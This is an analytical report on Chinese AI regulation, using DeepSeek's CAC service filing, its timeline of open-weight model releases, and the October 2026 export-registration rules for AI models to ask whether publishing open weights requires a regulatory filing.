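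Cheung and Wang see the policy as more deliberate. They say Beijing supports open weights because they compensate for a shortage of computing power, give domestic chipmakers models to optimise for, and let government offices, banks and the military run AI offline. This is a good explanation of why officials have been so permissive, but it is compatible with Webster's view that they could still change course. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* adds that leaders of Chinese AI labs reported no government pressure to close their models, but it warns that the consensus in favour of open weights may be less durable than the labs believe.

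Webster's argument concerns how much risk the government will accept and does not imply a filing exemption. DeepSeek's releases are a poor test of whether publishing weights requires filing because the company already has a filed service. A better test would be a developer that publishes a capable model in mainland China, offers no public service and has never filed anything. If regulators knowingly left several such developers alone, that would be decent evidence that publishing weights does not require filing, though the developers would still have no published exemption to cite if officials changed their minds.

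A decline in open releases would not prove that the rules had tightened. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through an API, a decision Webster attributes mainly to business reasons. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

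## DeepSeek: a filed service and freely published weights

DeepSeek, an AI company founded in Hangzhou in July 2023, runs a chatbot, sells API access and publishes the weights of its main models. Other companies run those weights too, so a person in China can use a DeepSeek model without being DeepSeek's customer.

The chatbot falls under the Interim Measures because anyone in mainland China can use it. The API is also a service, and DeepSeek keeps some control over what passes through it. *Chat Completions API*, a page in DeepSeek's Chinese developer documentation, describes how customers can send an ID for each of their own users, partly to help DeepSeek with content safety. DeepSeek has no such link to people who download the weights and run them on their own machines. Uploading the weights alone probably doesn't require a filing.

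### What the CAC's lists show

Wired reported that DeepSeek was entry 152 in an August 2024 update of the CAC's list. The number is plausible, since China Daily reported 64 filed services in December 2023 and 188 in August 2024. If the entries are in order of filing, DeepSeek completed its filing between January and August 2024.

The Xinhua report that China Daily carried in April 2025 counted DeepSeek among the filed services, and it is better evidence of what kind of filing this was. The report is about generative AI services and cites the CAC's website, so DeepSeek had a generative AI filing, not just an algorithm filing.

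DeepSeek probably had algorithm filings as well. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of CAC records up to April 2025 by the consultancy Trivium China, counts three DeepSeek records across a list of 3,234 algorithms for synthetic media and a list of 505 generative AI services. The second figure is well above that spring's count of 346 filed services, probably because it includes applications that local offices had registered. Trivium China does not break down the three records by type. They could be one generative AI filing and two algorithm filings, perhaps for the chatbot and the API, but this is a guess.

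The number on a product usually shows which kind of record it has. In Trivium China's examples, generative AI entries combine a place, a name and a date, as in "Beijing-MathGPT-20231016", while algorithm filings have a long string of digits.

It is less clear which DeepSeek company made the filing. A 2024 DeepSeek user agreement names a Beijing company and a Hangzhou company as its parties. DeepSeek (2026) updated its terms of use in March, and these name only a Hangzhou company as owner and operator. Both documents are contracts with users, so they don't establish who applied to the regulator. Xinhua's report gives neither the applicant nor the full name of the service, so it is also unclear whether the filing covers the API as well as the chatbot.

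### Model releases before and after the filing

DeepSeek published weights both before and after its service appeared on the list. Wikipedia's *DeepSeek LLM* places the first open releases between November 2023 and January 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the dates of V3 and of R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. The encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)* gives the dates of the app and V3.2, and DW reported the preview of V4.

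| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2024 | First models with open weights |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek reportedly on the CAC's list as entry 152 |
| Late December 2024 | V3 |
| 10 January 2025 | Chatbot app |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 |
| April 2025 | Xinhua names DeepSeek among filed services |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| April 2026 | Preview of V4 |

DeepSeek's first releases are the most relevant to whether publishing weights requires a filing. Only 64 services had completed filing by December 2023, so DeepSeek's filing, entry 152, almost certainly came after its first weights were online. There appears to be no record of a penalty. But the Interim Measures were only about three months old when the weights came out in November 2023, and DeepSeek may already have had an application pending. The regulator's inaction over a few months, towards a company few people had heard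 of, is weak evidence of how it reads the rules.

A company may file a chatbot and replace the model behind it a few months later. Article 17 requires providers to keep their entry in the algorithm registry up to date, as the Guangzhou guide notes. Neither the article nor the guide explains when a new model also needs a new generative AI filing, and there is no known CAC statement about R1 or V4.

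There is a good case for requiring a fresh review, because the tests in a filing cover one particular model. A test from mid-2024 is weak evidence about a reasoning model released in January 2025. But the CAC lists services, not model versions, and a full review of every update would be slow for everyone. By April 2025 DeepSeek had released several generations of models and still had only three records of any kind, so the CAC does not seem to require a separate public entry for each one. It may have handled R1 as an amendment, or accepted the change without any formal step.

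R1's popularity alone could also have triggered a new security assessment under the 2018 rules. By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. If use in China rose similarly, DeepSeek had a strong reason to repeat its assessment, but whether it did is not publicly known.

All of these questions would arise even if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights secret, because they concern the model inside its public service.

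### Other companies' services and use abroad

Baidu and Alibaba's cloud divisions had made DeepSeek's V3 and R1 available by 3 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek*. Huawei and Tencent's cloud services did the same around that time. Alibaba Cloud still offers a range of DeepSeek models and lists V3.1, V3.2 and V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell a model.

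Permission under DeepSeek's licence does not affect what the CAC requires. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, an article by the lawyers 李 and 徐 for the law firm Guantao, describes an assistant that Zhejiang University built on V3 and government service systems in Guangdong, Jiangsu and elsewhere that connected to DeepSeek's models. The university's assistant is probably outside the Interim Measures if only students and staff can use it. A government portal that lets residents put questions to the model serves the public, but one where officials use the model to draft replies may count as in-house use.

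An app developer who uses DeepSeek through another company's servers also has to meet the app stores' requirements. In a compliance guide for these customers, SiliconFlow, a platform that runs open models for developers, warns that requirements differ between stores and explains how to get the documents they usually ask for. Developers evidently still need these documents despite DeepSeek's own filing.

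The Interim Measures mostly do not apply outside China. DeepSeek's app needs a filing only because it has users in China. The CAC has even less authority over a foreign company that downloads the weights. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that such a company can run the model on infrastructure it trusts without sending any prompts to DeepSeek.

### What commentators have made of the case

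DeepSeek's August 2024 registry entry does not show that the CAC cleared R1's weights for release, because the entry is about five months older than R1. Some descriptions of the registry give the impression that the CAC approved DeepSeek's open models, because they refer to filed models rather than filed services. In 2025 Zhang Guangyao, a deputy director of the CAC's network technology bureau, counted more than 490 "generative AI big models" that had completed filing, according to China Daily. Trivium China likewise uses DeepSeek as an example of a large language model in the records. This shorthand is harmless unless readers take it to mean that the CAC approved the release of R1's weights.

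DeepSeek was a filed provider for most of the period, so it is a poor test of the opposite claim, that it could publish freely because open-source releases are exempt. Zhu and colleagues made the general version of this argument in *Science*. DeepSeek's history is compatible with it, and the releases from before the filing lend it a little support.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm registry by November 2025, about two-thirds of them for generative AI services. Trivium China estimated from its own count of registry entries that about 2,000 companies in China were offering generative AI to the public.

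The registry is a good source for that purpose, but not for ranking developers. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records in April 2025 and DeepSeek had three, and Trivium China concludes that such numbers are a poor guide to innovation. Open weights make the counts even less reliable. Of the 3,739 records in Trivium China's data, 971 had "large model" in their names, and it suspects that most of these were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's Llama. If so, much of DeepSeek's influence in China is recorded under other companies' names.

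### The export registration of October 2026

In October 2026, news outlets reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI company MiniMax had "completed registration". The two companies had registered technology exports with the commerce ministry, and the CAC was not involved.

The requirement comes from Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on 16 October (商务部, 2026). They proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone exporting one of the proposed technologies must register first, even if the export has already begun.

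Registration applies in these cases:

- The owner transfers the technology to someone abroad, for instance by selling a patent.
- The owner licenses technology from within China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
- The commerce ministry notifies a company that some other export needs registration.

The exporter enters details about itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. These fields suit an ordinary licensing deal better than a public download, which has no single recipient or destination. But a developer who posts weights under an MIT licence is licensing them to users abroad, so an open release of a listed model seems to fit the second case.

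#### Which models are on the list

Most AI models are not on the proposed list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover core technology of models trained on highly sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises a more detailed explanation from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Models trained on "important data", a lower category than "core data", would face restrictions at any size. The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world.

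The last threshold is awkward for a company like DeepSeek because a model's rank depends on the test and can change within weeks. A developer near the top ten therefore has good reason to register even if it is unsure whether it has to.

#### How the draft treats open models

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion should cover the DeepSeek weights already on download sites. It does not cover DeepSeek's next model, which is not public until DeepSeek publishes it.

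The commerce ministry proposes automatic licensing for new releases. A spokesperson told Xinhua that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for this and other simplified treatment, so companies could in most cases export as soon as they had reported. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. Companies would still need a licence, and the proposal presumably offers no way to export models in the banned category.

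The ministry also said that, once the list is in force, a company would not be exporting a restricted model's technology by giving foreign users access through an API, an app, a website or online software, or by putting a lightweight version on a user's device. Deploying a restricted model locally abroad would count as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and an API sends out only the model's answers.

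As a result, the two systems cover almost opposite parts of DeepSeek's business:

| Activity | CAC filing | Export registration |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for mainland users | Yes | No |
| Publishing a new model's weights | Probably not | Probably, if the model is on the proposed list |
| Keeping published weights online | Probably not | No |
| App or API only for users abroad | No | No, on the ministry's explanation |
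| Installing a listed model on a foreign customer's servers | No | Yes |

#### What DeepSeek and MiniMax did

The claim that the two companies had registered comes from a Yuyuan Tantian post of 22 October, six days after the announcement. According to the post, as reproduced in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), they had completed the registration formalities (登记手续) and gone ahead with open-source release and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as "state approval", which is too strong because the announcement calls for exporters to submit information and does not mention a ministry decision. Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

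The post does not identify DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a newspaper report republished by 凤凰网, says that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. Registering the forthcoming models makes sense because the public-domain exclusion cannot apply to them yet. MiniMax may have included the recent ones because their weights were not yet public, or as a precaution.

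Neither registration is evidence that publishing weights requires a CAC filing. If anything, the episode shows that Chinese regulators can write a rule that covers open releases when they want to. They did so in export law, where the concern is foreign access to the technology rather than what the mainland public reads.

The consultation on the list closed on 15 November 2026. By early December there appeared to be no report that the ministries had adopted the revised version, so the temporary registration apparently still applies. Once the list takes effect, developers will need an export licence to publish a restricted model. How easily they get one will depend on whether the final text keeps the automatic licensing the ministry has proposed.
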